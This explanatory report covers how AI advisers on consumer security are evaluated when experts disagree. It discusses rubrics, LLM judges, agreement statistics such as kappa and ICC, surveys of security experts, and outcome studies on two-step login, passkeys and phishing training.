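# Evaluating AI advisers when experts disagree about which advice matters

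## What an AI adviser is scored against, and what expert disagreement does to the score

An AI adviser is an AI model, usually a chatbot, that answers people who want to know what to do. Most run on a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to reply to requests. People consult these advisers about illness, money, scams and hacked accounts, and researchers and AI companies try to measure how good the answers are. For many questions, they do this by comparing the answers with expert opinion. The comparison is fairly straightforward when experts agree, but they disagree in some fields where people now seek advice, such as the security of ordinary people's devices and accounts.

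Two security experts might answer the question "How do I keep my accounts safe?" differently. One recommends starting with a password manager, a program that creates and remembers a different password for every account. Many people reuse passwords, so a thief who steals one from a badly run online shop can try it at the bank. The other would start with the email account and turn on two-step login, which requires a code or a tap on the phone as well as the password. Most other accounts send their password-reset links to that inbox, so whoever controls it can take over those accounts. Both experts are right about the danger they describe, and each would endorse the other's advice. They disagree about what the person should do with half an hour this evening. Surveys of security professionals have found the same kind of disagreement on a far larger scale.

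If an AI adviser recommended two-step login first, an evaluator who had consulted only the expert who favours password managers would mark the answer down, but one who had consulted only the other expert would give the same answer full marks.

Many people receive such answers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health reason, with 25% trying to work out what is causing a symptom and 15% wanting help deciding whether to see a doctor. In the same June 2026 survey, 51% of adults said they used chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two thirds of chatbot users ask them about health. The figures for security are rougher. One of the better known comes from OpenAI, which has a product to promote. Its September 2025 newsletter, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*,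 estimates that people send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check whether something is a scam. Many people do need help with security, as about three in ten Americans have had at least one online account taken over by somebody else, according to Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026).

### The reference standard

The *reference standard* is whatever evaluators score an answer against. The term comes from medicine, where it means the best available way to tell whether a patient has a disease. Doctors check quicker or cheaper tests against it. For advice, the reference standard is usually measured outcomes, official guidelines or expert judgment.

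A measured outcome is what happened to people who took the advice. *AI advice in the real world*, by a group of security researchers at New York University, proposes a central question for evaluation: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" To answer it for the two experts above, an evaluator would recruit two similar groups, give one the password-manager advice and the other the two-step advice, and count the hijacked accounts in each a year later. Such a study is expensive because it needs many people. If 5% of one group and 4% of the other lost an account, the evaluator would need nearly 7,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of telling the difference from luck.

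An official guideline takes less work to use, because it is public and dated and anyone can check an answer against it. For instance, the US standards agency NIST tells organisations that run login systems not to make people change their passwords on a schedule, but to force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen one. For procedural detail, such as which menu holds the switch for two-step login, the manufacturer's documentation serves the same purpose. NYU advises AI developers to prefer such documentation, government guidance and academic research to forums and product marketing. But guidelines for the public tend to be lists. In its Secure Our World campaign, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the public four steps (strong passwords, two-step login, watching for fraudulent messages, software updates) but did not say which one to choose if a person has time for only one.

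Evaluators use expert judgment where outcomes and guidelines don't provide a standard to score against. They can ask experts to write a model answer, list what a good answer should contain, or grade the AI adviser's answer directly. Evaluators rely on this approach heavily because it works for any question, including one that nobody has studied. But the score then depends on which experts they ask. Guidelines have the same problem to some extent, because committees of experts write them and rely largely on their own judgment when there is little evidence about outcomes.

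User satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. But people who ask whether a symptom is serious usually ask because they cannot tell, so they are in a weak position to judge the reply.

### What experts disagree about

"The experts disagree" can describe quite different situations, and they damage a score in different ways.

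*Validity disagreement* is disagreement about whether an advice item (one recommended action) helps at all. The standard example in security is changing every password every 90 days. Defenders argue that a stolen password then stops working within three months. Critics reply that people who must keep changing passwords choose weak ones and change a digit at the end, which an attacker can guess. The two sides cannot both be right about the net effect on the same users, and evidence could in principle show which is wrong.

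*Priority disagreement* is the dispute over the password manager and the email account, where the experts agree that both advice items help but differ on which comes first. The order matters because people have a limited amount of time and effort for security, which researchers call the compliance budget, and they may never get to the ninth item on a list.

Experts may also disagree over the wording or scope of a single advice item. To prevent the same fraud, one expert might tell people never to click a link in an email, while another tells them not to click links in messages they did not expect. The first rule is easier to remember, but the narrower one is easier to follow because ordinary services send links that their customers need.

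Entailment, a test from the study of language, helps to tell these apart. One passage entails another if the second follows logically from the first. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked for entailment in both directions to see whether an AI model gives consistent security advice when it receives the same question several times. Applied to experts, the method distinguishes two of the cases rather well. "Change passwords every 90 days" and "do not change passwords on a schedule" contradict each other. "Turn on two-step login with an authenticator app" entails "turn on two-step login", but the reverse is not true, so the advice differs only in how specific it is. The method can miss disagreement about priorities. If two experts recommend the same ten measures in opposite orders, an item-by-item comparison would find them in full agreement.

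Some disagreements about priority also arise because experts have different users in mind, and experts who don't say which user they mean can look more divided than they are. The expert who puts password managers first may be imagining someone with 80 shopping accounts, while the other may be imagining someone who relies on one email account for almost everything. The NYU group describes a more serious case, a person whose abusive partner has access to their phone. Changing a password or settings could alert the partner, provoke retaliation or destroy evidence, so technically sound advice that suits nearly everyone else may be the wrong first step for this person.

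### One correct answer per question

The simplest test of an AI adviser is a list of questions with an answer key. Validity disagreement is an awkward but manageable problem for such a test. The evaluator can ask the model a yes-or-no question about the 90-day rule, take the answer key from the current guideline, and correct it if better evidence arrives. If the experts are evenly split and no guideline exists, the evaluator can drop the question and lose little.

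Disagreement about priorities does more damage to the score. Suppose ten experts are asked what a person should do first to protect their accounts. Six choose the password manager and four choose two-step login on the email account, so the evaluator records the password manager as the correct answer. An AI adviser that recommends two-step login then scores zero, the same as one that recommends installing a second antivirus program, although all ten experts would much rather see a relative follow the two-step advice.

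If the test had 50 questions, each with the same six-to-four split, the average panel member would score 60% on the panel's own test. An AI adviser that had learned the majority's preferences would score 100%, but the extra 40 points would not reflect any security knowledge that the experts lacked. The answer key is also fragile, because the correct answer to a question would flip if two members of the majority were replaced by people of the opposite opinion. Good figures on how much each measure reduces the risk for a particular kind of person would give the ranking a firmer basis than a vote.

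The obvious fixes have drawbacks. An evaluator who accepts either answer can still mark the antivirus recommendation wrong, but can no longer tell an answer that prioritizes advice well from one that is merely harmless. Removing every question on which the experts split leaves only the questions people need least help with. Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into security advice, say that users' main difficulty is choosing which advice to act on, ahead of the quality of the advice itself.

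### Rubrics and graders

Chatbots give advice in paragraphs, which rarely fit an answer key. Evaluators therefore often grade them with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that frequently have points attached. Unlike an answer key, a rubric allows partial credit. For the account question, it might award four points for recommending a password manager, four for two-step login on the email account and two for software updates, and deduct three for telling the person to change every password monthly.

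It also turns priorities into numbers that someone has to choose. If the password manager is worth five points and two-step login three, an answer that covers only the password manager scores higher than one that covers only two-step login, and swapping the points reverses the result.

Kim and colleagues used a simple rubric. For each of 270 questions from real users, two language models each drafted a checklist of yes-or-no items that a correct answer should cover. Two researchers reviewed all 540 drafts and merged them into one checklist per question. Because a language model can word its answer differently each time, the team collected ten answers to every question from each model under test. Three *LLM judges*, language models that apply a rubric to another model's answers in place of a human grader, scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 4 or lower meant poor and 7 or higher meant good.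 The researchers averaged the three scores.

Checklists make it practical to grade thousands of answers, but a checklist that records only coverage ignores the order of the advice. An answer that lists 12 measures in no particular order can score higher than one that gives only the two most urgent. The NYU group wants an adviser to give the safest next steps instead of a long generic list. An evaluator can add an item about what should come first, but must then find experts who agree on it.

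### How to read an agreement figure

Because so much depends on graders, evaluators usually have at least two of them mark the same answers and report the *inter-rater agreement*, which is how far they reach the same verdict. The plainest version is a percentage. It can mislead, since two graders who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose that two graders each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not:

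| | Grader B: acceptable | Grader B: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A: not acceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, or 80%. Each grader accepts 80% of the answers, so if both handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone would give 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

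κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. On a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, and which they admitted was arbitrary, 0.38 counts as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". If each grader had accepted only half of the answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance alone would produce 50% agreement and kappa would be 0.60.

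The same percentage agreement can therefore correspond to very different values of kappa. Before grading anything, two researchers on Kim and colleagues' team independently sorted 1,325 user messages by whether they concerned security or privacy, and at first they agreed on 83%. Kappa would be 0.66 if each had put half of the messages in the security or privacy category, but about 0.06 if each had put one in ten there.

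For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 10, evaluators often report an *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random noise. If the answers account for 6 units of variance, the graders' differing strictness for 1 and noise for 3, the ICC is 6 / 10, or 0.60. Some evaluators leave strictness out, because a grader who always gives two points less still ranks the answers correctly. This raises the ICC to 6 / 9, or 0.67. Others report the reliability of an average over several graders, which for three graders is about 0.82 with strictness included.

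Kappa and the ICC measure how much graders differ, but not why. A kappa of 0.38 may come from hasty grading, which training can improve. It may also come from two careful graders who disagree about what a user should do first, and training would raise their agreement only by teaching one of them to grade against their own judgment. High agreement doesn't prove that the rubric is sound either. Two graders who learn to pass only answers that open with a password manager may reach a kappa close to 1, and so may two who learn to pass only answers that open with the email account. The two pairs would then give opposite verdicts on the same answer.

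## How far security experts disagree about advice for ordinary users

The expert who starts with the password manager and the one who starts with the email account might be an unusual pair. For *no one can hack my mind* (2015), the Google researchers Ion, Reeder and Consolvo surveyed 231 people with at least five years of experience in computer security. The survey, run in early 2014, began with a similar question, asking each expert for the top three pieces of advice they would give to a user who is not tech-savvy. The experts lived in 26 countries and had jobs ranging from network administrator to chief executive. About 80% came through Google's own security blog, which may explain why 13 of the experts recommended Google's Chrome browser, but loyalty to Google probably didn't affect most of the other answers.

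The experts replied in their own words, and the researchers sorted the replies into advice items. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same tenth of the replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77. Some experts gave more or fewer than three items and others put two in one sentence, so the total came to 837, or about 3.6 per expert. The researchers counted 152 different items among the 837.

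The most common item was to keep systems and software up to date, which 90 of the 231 experts named. The next most common were using unique passwords (68 experts), strong passwords (58), two-step login (36), antivirus software (35) and a password manager (33). Of the 152 items, 107 had the support of three experts or fewer. One of these was to travel with an encrypted hard drive containing Tor, a browser that hides where its user is connecting from.

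### What two experts have in common

The published counts are enough to calculate how many items two randomly drawn experts would share. If *n* of the 231 experts named an item, the chance that both members of the pair named it is

n/231 × (n − 1)/230

For software updates, this is 90/231 × 89/230, or about 0.151. Adding up the chances for all the items gives the average number that a pair has in common:

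| Advice item | Experts who named it | Chance that both experts named it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep systems and software up to date | 90 | 0.151 |
| Use unique passwords | 68 | 0.086 |
| Use strong passwords | 58 | 0.062 |
| Use two-step login | 36 | 0.024 |
| Use antivirus software | 35 | 0.022 |
| Use a password manager | 33 | 0.020 |
| 39 other items | 4 to 24 each | 0.077 in total |
| 107 rarest items | 1 to 3 each | about 0.003 in total |
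| **All 152 items** | | **about 0.445** |

On average, two experts therefore share just under 0.45 items, although each named about 3.6. Because that average is below 0.45, at least 55% of pairs share none.

This small overlap does not show that the experts disagreed. If all 231 had agreed on a list of 30 equally good items and each had picked 3.6 of them at random, two experts would share 3.6 × 3.6 / 30, or about 0.43 items on average, which is close to the real figure. With so few answers from each person, it is impossible to tell experts who hold opposing views from experts who see many good options and have little reason to prefer one.

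Sorting the answers into narrow items also lowered the overlap. The researchers counted "use antivirus software" and "keep antivirus software up to date" as separate items, and did the same with being suspicious in general and being suspicious of links in emails. They also grouped the items under 14 topics, such as account security and email habits, though some fitted none of them. By the same calculation, two experts share on average 0.78 topics out of the roughly 2.6 each mentioned, an overlap of 30%, compared with 12% for individual answers. Fine sorting therefore explains part of the disagreement, but most of what two experts say still differs even when using a password manager and choosing a memorable passphrase count as the same answer.

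### Advice that experts endorse but leave out

Later in the survey, the same experts rated 20 common advice items from one to five. Ion and colleagues told them to consider both how well the advice protects a user and how realistic it is to follow. For the most popular items, the ratings can be set beside the answers to the first question:

| Advice item | Experts who named it in their top three | Experts who rated it "very good" |
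|---|---|---|
| Install updates | 39% | 65% (operating system) |
| Use unique passwords | 29% | 49% |
| Use strong passwords | 25% | 48% |
| Use two-step login | 16% | 47% |
| Use a password manager | 14% | 48% |

More than three times as many experts gave the password manager the highest mark as had put it in their top three. The gap is even wider for automatic updates, which 8% had put in their top three and 72% rated highly. Experts evidently left out a lot of advice that they thought excellent. For these items, the low overlap between their lists suggests that experts had different priorities, or no strong preference, rather than that they disagreed about whether the advice works.

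The ratings do not provide an order of priority either, because four of the five items in the table are within two percentage points of each other. An evaluator deciding whether an AI adviser should recommend unique passwords before two-step login would find that more experts thought of unique passwords when answering the first question, but that they rated the two about equally when answering the second.

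### Variants that conflict

Some of the 152 items are hard to follow together. Eleven experts told users never to click on links in emails, while nine ruled out only links from unknown senders. Another eight told people to check where a link leads before clicking. The rule about unknown senders doesn't protect users when an attacker has taken over a friend's account, and four experts warned people to be suspicious even of senders they know.

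Advice on passwords was similarly mixed. Thirty-three experts recommended a password manager, seven recommended passphrases, and five told people to write their passwords down, preferably somewhere safe. At least one other expert contradicted those five by telling people not to write passwords down. Password managers, passphrases and written lists all address the same problem, which is that people cannot remember many strong passwords, but a user who receives all three as separate instructions cannot tell that one may be enough.

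A checklist made from the experts' answers would include these conflicts, so an AI adviser could earn points both for telling people to write passwords down and for telling them not to. The problem is smaller for updates, antivirus software and backups, where the experts who raised the subject gave largely consistent advice.

### Rating advice one item at a time

For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues collected advice from the web and asked experts to judge it. They had 50 online workers write search queries and asked ten security specialists and librarians to recommend websites. This produced 1,264 documents about security and privacy, of which 614 contained advice for ordinary users. Two researchers extracted 2,780 instances of advice from those 614 and reduced them to 374 different items.

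US government websites alone offered 205 of the 374. *Understanding Root Causes for Online Cybersecurity Advice Challenges* (Neil, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who write security advice. The difficulties they described contribute to advice that covers too many topics and is written haphazardly. Long lists may therefore reflect how organisations produce advice as well as the opinions of individual experts.

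Redmiles and colleagues recruited 41 experts, mostly practitioners and only three academics, and paid them a dollar for each item they rated. The experts received the items in random batches of ten, and three experts rated each item. They first judged whether following the advice would make a typical user more secure, no more secure or less secure. All three experts expected an improvement from 248 items, and two of the three did for another 85, so a majority of raters expected an improvement from 333 items, or 89%.

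The experts also estimated how much each helpful item would reduce a user's risk, and the median was 37.5%. If ten items each reduced the risk by this much independently, less than 1% of it would remain, and the experts had approved 333 items. Either the benefits overlap heavily, as they do for unique passwords and a password manager, or the estimates are too generous, and a person who rates one item at a time has no reason to notice either problem.

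### How 118 items reached the top five

In the study's best-known result, the experts placed 118 items among the top five things they would recommend. Redmiles and colleagues describe this as part of a crisis of prioritization. The researchers did not get this number by having each of the 41 experts pick five items.

Three experts rated each helpful item as the number one behaviour, top three, top five, top ten, worth recommending but not in the top ten, or not worth recommending, and the researchers took the median rating. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019) reports that three items were rated number one, 22 top three, 118 top five, 187 top ten, 39 worth recommending below that and five not worth recommending. Counting items with higher ratings, 143 were in the top five and 330 of the 374 were in the top ten.

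Disagreement between strict experts cannot explain why 143 of the 374 items had a middle rating in the top five or higher. An expert who reserved the "top five" label for a real top five would give that rating, or a higher one, to only five items. With three ratings per item, a group of such experts would give 15 of these ratings in total, on average. An item needs two of them to have a middle rating in the top five, so at most about seven items could qualify, and fewer if the experts had different favourites. The 143 items that qualified needed at least 286 of these ratings.

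The experts must have used "top five" loosely, to mean something like "important". The format encouraged this, since nobody had to remove one item to make room for another, and an expert rating a random batch of ten could not know which items would come later. Seeing more of the list does not seem to have made experts stricter, since those who rated 30 or more items did not differ significantly in their priority ratings from those who rated fewer. However, even the experts who rated more items were not comparing them directly.

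In the 2014 survey, Ion and colleagues made experts choose advice without showing them the alternatives. Redmiles and colleagues showed experts a few alternatives at a time and did not require a choice between them. Neither survey measured how experts would order the same ten items for the same person. The low overlap in the first survey probably exaggerates how much experts differ, and the 118 items in the second mainly show how reluctant they are to call sound advice unimportant.

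### High agreement without a ranking

Redmiles and colleagues report an ICC of 0.876 for efficacy, which is compatible with the confusion over priorities because the experts were asked only whether each piece of advice helps. They could have given identical answers for every item and still left 333 items tied for first place. Ranking the helpful items would require the experts to agree on differences among them, which they were not asked about.

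The estimates of risk reduction are too crude to separate those items. The scale stopped at "more than 50%", and measures as different as using a password manager and using an air gap (keeping a computer off every network) both had a median estimate of 50%. Yet the closely related items "use encryption" and "encrypt your hard drive" received 50% and 5%. With three raters per item, a gap like this may depend on which raters happened to assess each item.

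Even on whether advice helps, the published votes show weaker agreement than the ICC of 0.876 suggests. Experts expected an improvement in 945 of the 1,122 ratings, or 84%. If those favorable ratings had been spread at random, all three experts would have approved about 60% of the items, compared with the 66% they all actually approved. Scoring an improvement as 1, no effect as 0 and harm as −1 gives an ICC of about 0.25 for a single expert and 0.5 for the average of three. The 0.876 probably comes from another form of the calculation, such as the reliability of an average over many more raters.

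Three raters can also agree with each other and contradict official advice. One of the 374 items told users not to change their passwords unless someone had compromised them. All three experts who rated it called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would increase a user's risk by 30%. By then, NIST had advised against routine password changes for two years. An evaluator who used these three experts as the reference standard would have marked down an AI adviser for repeating the official guidance.

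It is also unclear whether the three experts represent their profession. In the 2014 survey, only three of 231 experts put frequent password changes among their top three recommendations. The two results are compatible, because an expert may object to advice against changing passwords without thinking that regular changes belong in the top three. But they would give an evaluator very different impressions of what experts believe.

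### What users put first

Members of the public were no stricter than the experts. Three of them rated each item, and the median rating was "number one" for 51 items and "top three" for another 96. Neither group had supplied a complete ranking, so Redmiles estimated one from each group's ratings. Comparing the two rankings gave a Kendall's tau of 0.175.

This statistic is the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At 0.175, experts and users agree on the order of about 59 in every 100 pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since both rankings rest on three ratings per item and random variation pulls the statistic towards zero. Still, the figures offer little support for replacing expert priorities with users' own sense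 of what matters.

### Repeat surveys

Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the 2014 survey with 75 experts, most of them European. With one exception, the most common pieces of expert advice had hardly changed, which suggests that experts don't differ mainly by chance. The rarer advice varied more, but some variation is inevitable, because an item that one person in 231 mentions will often be missing from a sample of 75 even if nobody has changed their mind. The ratings that Redmiles and colleagues collected suggest a similar core of advice. The three items their experts rated number one include updating devices and using unique passwords, and two-step login has a median rating of "top three".

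Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, repeated the survey in 2024 with 75 experts and 990 members of the US public, and interviewed another 35 experts at security events. They looked at what people do to protect themselves and what they think of various pieces of advice. Experts and the public had moved closer together on two-step login, which 99% of the experts and 93% of the public used for at least one account, and on antivirus software. Five years earlier, the share listing antivirus software among their three main precautions was 34 percentage points higher for the public than for experts. By 2024 the gap was 13 points.

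Experts and the public had not converged on password managers. Among experts, 59% named one among their three main precautions, compared with 5% of the public, and 44% of the public did not use one. Experts gave using a password manager the fourth-highest average rating of 27 pieces of advice. When the public rated how likely they were to follow each piece, only five scored lower.

The experts' own habits did become more alike, however. In 2014, 12% named a password manager among their three main precautions, so the chance that two random experts would both name one was between 1% and 2%. In the study by Ortloff and colleagues, 59% named one, which raises that chance to about 34%. Password managers alone now create nearly as much overlap between two experts' habits as all the items together created between their recommendations in 2014. The change may partly reflect who took part. Ortloff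 and colleagues found 48 of their 75 experts through personal contacts, and 43% of the group worked at universities, up from 15% in 2014. People who know each other or work in the same field are more likely to have similar habits.

Some experts also recommend things they do not do themselves. In the 2024 survey, 89% rated automatic software updates as good advice, but only 32% let their own operating system update itself automatically, a smaller share than among the public. Several preferred to wait to see whether an update was stable. The advice never to enter a password on a site that an email links to was approved by 77% and followed by 60%. Ortloff and colleagues report a larger gap for not opening attachments from unknown senders, which 80% of experts endorsed and only 11% did. That gap is less reliable, because the 11% figure appears to come from a question about opening the emails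 themselves, which is much less dangerous.

Experts' own habits are a poor standard for evaluating advice to other people. An expert who checks each update before installing it has skills that the typical user lacks, and can reasonably recommend automatic updates to everyone else.

### Where experts are split

Ratings have one advantage over lists of three, which is that they show when experts think an item is bad. In the 2024 survey, experts again rated each item from one to five. The table counts 1 and 2 as poor and 4 and 5 as good:

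| Advice item | Poor | Middle | Good | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on automatic updates | 3% | 8% | 89% | 0% |
| Use a password manager | 2% | 13% | 84% | 0% |
| Use passkeys | 16% | 17% | 51% | 16% |
| Use antivirus software | 32% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| Don't write passwords on paper | 32% | 24% | 41% | 3% |
| Ask AI for security advice | 49% | 23% | 25% | 3% |

Experts hardly disagree about the first two items, so an evaluator can safely expect an AI adviser to support both. The ratings don't show which it should mention first, because seven of the 27 items averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, and with only 75 raters, differences of a tenth of a point mean very little.

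The experts are split on antivirus software and on writing passwords down. Part of the split may come from ambiguous wording. Some of the experts whom Ortloff and colleagues interviewed pointed out that Windows now comes with good protection, so one expert may have read "use antivirus software" as advice to keep that protection on, and another as advice to buy a product that most people no longer need. The danger of writing passwords down also depends on who can get at the paper, which is fairly safe from a criminal abroad but not from somebody in the same house.

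Many experts, however, had no opinion on passkeys. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's phone or computer, which the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN. In the detailed results, 16% of the experts answered that they did not know how good the advice to use passkeys was (the paper's text has 24%, which seems to be the share who rated it very good). Among the public, 11% could not say how effective passkeys were. In both groups, 39% reported using them. An evaluator who recorded only the average rating would mistake this uncertainty for lukewarm support.

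Both groups had a low opinion of AI as a source of security advice. Among the public, 27% considered asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT effective, 38% considered it ineffective, and 31% said they were likely to do it. In the interviews, experts mostly described AI as a risk, for example because companies might train models on what users type. These opinions date from 2024 and reflect the reputation of chatbots, since nobody graded actual answers for the survey.

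The rating question can also make experts look more divided than they are. Both the original survey and the 2024 version asked for a single mark that combined how effective the advice was with how realistic it was. In 2019, Busse and colleagues tested this by giving some experts the combined question and others two separate ones. According to Ortloff and colleagues, effectiveness and realism differed for passwords, two-step login, links and attachments, and application updates. Two experts may agree that two-step login stops attackers but give it different marks because one of them doubts that people will put up with it. Their disagreement is about users, so research on users can help to settle it.

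It is harder to tell which users the experts had in mind, because the surveys described the person receiving the advice only as "non-tech-savvy" or as a typical user. Several experts interviewed in 2024 wanted advice for particular groups and devices instead, and one said that in many countries almost nobody has a computer any more because people use phones and tablets.

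## What outcome evidence can settle

If one expert recommends setting up a password manager first and another recommends two-step login first, counting hijacked accounts among people who followed each recommendation could in principle show which order protects people better. Researchers have published few such counts for everyday security advice, partly because serious harm is rare and attackers change their methods. Experts also tend to word their advice so that no count could contradict it.

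### Claims that no observation can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) concluded that nobody can refute a statement of the form "you are not secure unless you do X", whatever X is.

The argument is that no outcome can refute the statement that an account is secure only if its owner does X. Refuting it would require an account that is secure although its owner does not do X. But "secure" means that nothing bad will happen to the account, usually with no end date. A break-in proves that an account was not secure, but no number of years without one can prove that it is. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, and an advocate of longer passwords can always answer that the attack is still to come.

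Mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for outcome evidence, because it relies on assumptions about what attackers can do. For example, someone might prove that short passwords fail against a thief who has stolen a website's password file. If no thief ever gets the file, the proof is still valid, but a longer password has gained the user nothing.

Mistaken advice therefore tends to accumulate, as new attacks justify adding items and no observation justifies removing any. Herley cites a calculation about the rule to use a different password for every account. A person with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength would have to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. Nobody can follow the rule from memory, and unique passwords are only one way to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another.

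Many experts would object that they claim only that X makes people safer, not that it makes them completely secure. Herley replies that advocates can protect this version from refutation too. If people who do X lose as many accounts as people who don't, an advocate can say that X is a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers have found an easier route for now, or that the study was too small. Any of these replies may be correct. But if no result would count against X, the advocate is no longer claiming anything about outcomes. Herley proposes that advocates state beforehand when X should make a visible difference. For example, they could predict that among people whose password has leaked, those with two-step login will lose fewer accounts in the next month, and a study could show that this is false.

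In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reject refutation as the test because they consider the idea that science advances by refuting logical statements outdated. They were answering a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot, but their objection also applies here. Biologists and sociologists work out mechanisms and combine evidence from case studies, natural experiments and trials, and astrophysicists study supernovae without experimenting on them. On this view, the case for unique passwords need not wait for a trial, because criminals are known to try passwords stolen from one site on others.

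The objection is stronger for validity disagreement than for priority disagreement. A known mechanism can show that unique passwords and two-step login both help, but not which prevents more takeovers. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) keeps a role for refutation and proposes that security claims be revised as people find counterexamples. Such revision corrects claims that a measure is sufficient, since one successful attack refutes them, but it does not remove unnecessary items from a list of advice.

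### Rare harms and attackers who adapt

Some claims are testable in principle but would take very large trials to test. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. A one-year trial would need about 47 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a measure halves this risk.

Attackers also respond to defences, so a sound measurement can go out of date. From January through April 2025, criminals made fraudulent trades worth ¥304.9 billion ($2.1 billion) through hijacked online brokerage accounts in Japan (The Japan Times, 2025). By mid-May, 74 brokerages had made two-step login mandatory. Rakuten Securities, one of the early targets, said it had seen no unauthorised logins since upgrading its defences at the start of the month. But across the industry, fraudulent trades fell by only 21%, from 2,910 in April to 2,289 in May, and the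 number of affected firms nearly doubled, according to Finance Magnates' *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*.

The criminals may have moved on to firms with weaker defences. Slow adoption could also explain the figures, since remarks published by Mondo Visione show the government still urging investors that September to turn on the two-step login their brokers offered. Without a control group, we cannot tell how much each contributed. In October, Japan's Financial Services Agency (2025) began to require a form of two-step login that resists phishing, which uses fake messages and websites to trick people into revealing passwords and codes. The Financial Services Agency (2026) was still reporting incidents at the end of the following March.

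### Two-step login

People also face different kinds of attacker, and the same measure doesn't stop them all equally well. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured this at Google. When a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for further proof of identity. The researchers used separate evidence to pick out hijackers' attempts from the first half of 2018, and then checked how often the hijackers failed to provide that proof:

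| Proof requested | Automated attacks stopped | Phishing attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| State the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |

The sample contained 300,000 challenges to automated programs and 50,867 to phishers, but only 453 to attackers who had singled out a victim, so the last column is the least precise. The researchers think prompts work better than text messages partly because the prompt shows where the sign-in is coming from, which may alert the owner. An attacker who gave up or tried another route counted as stopped. Some automated programs may only have been checking whether a password worked, so the 100% figures could overstate how well the defence works.

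*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared Microsoft business accounts with and without two-step login over five months in 2022. Specialists reviewed a set of suspicious accounts and confirmed 1,525 compromises among those with two-step login and 15,195 among those without. The team then used random samples of all accounts to estimate that the specialists had caught about 2.6% of compromises with two-step login and 0.21% of those without. This implies totals of roughly 59,000 and 7.1 million compromises, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts, a reduction of 99.2% with two-step login.

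Neither study assigned two-step login at random. Organisations that require it probably take other precautions too, which would make it look more effective than it is. But even if those precautions had already made their accounts ten times safer, two-step login would still have cut the remaining risk by about 92%. Meyer and colleagues also looked at 7,861 accounts with two-step login where attackers had tried to get in with a leaked password. The second step stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's app in about 1%.

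### Passkeys

Passkeys should resist phishing better than codes do, because the user's device will only use a passkey on the website it belongs to. Hardware security keys perform the same check, and they stopped every phishing attack in Doerfler and colleagues' data. But there were so few of these cases that the margin of error was 28 percentage points.

Newer figures for passkeys mostly concern adoption and convenience. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes them, reports that 75% of consumers have enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. It also reports that a third had experienced an account compromise or received notice of a breach. Because that figure includes breach notices as well as hijacked accounts, it is a poor measure of whether passkeys prevent takeovers. In separate data the FIDO Alliance collected from companies, signing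 in with a passkey took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for other methods, and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63%. These are good reasons to recommend passkeys, but ranking them against other protections requires counts of takeovers.

### Phishing training

The effect of two-step login is so large that a study without random assignment can detect it. A study of phishing training needs a stricter design. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw one of four kinds of training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

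Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email made a much larger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. On the vacation email, the untrained group clicked 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%. If a company without a control group had sent the vacation email first and the password email last, it would have seen clicks fall by 94% and might have credited its training.

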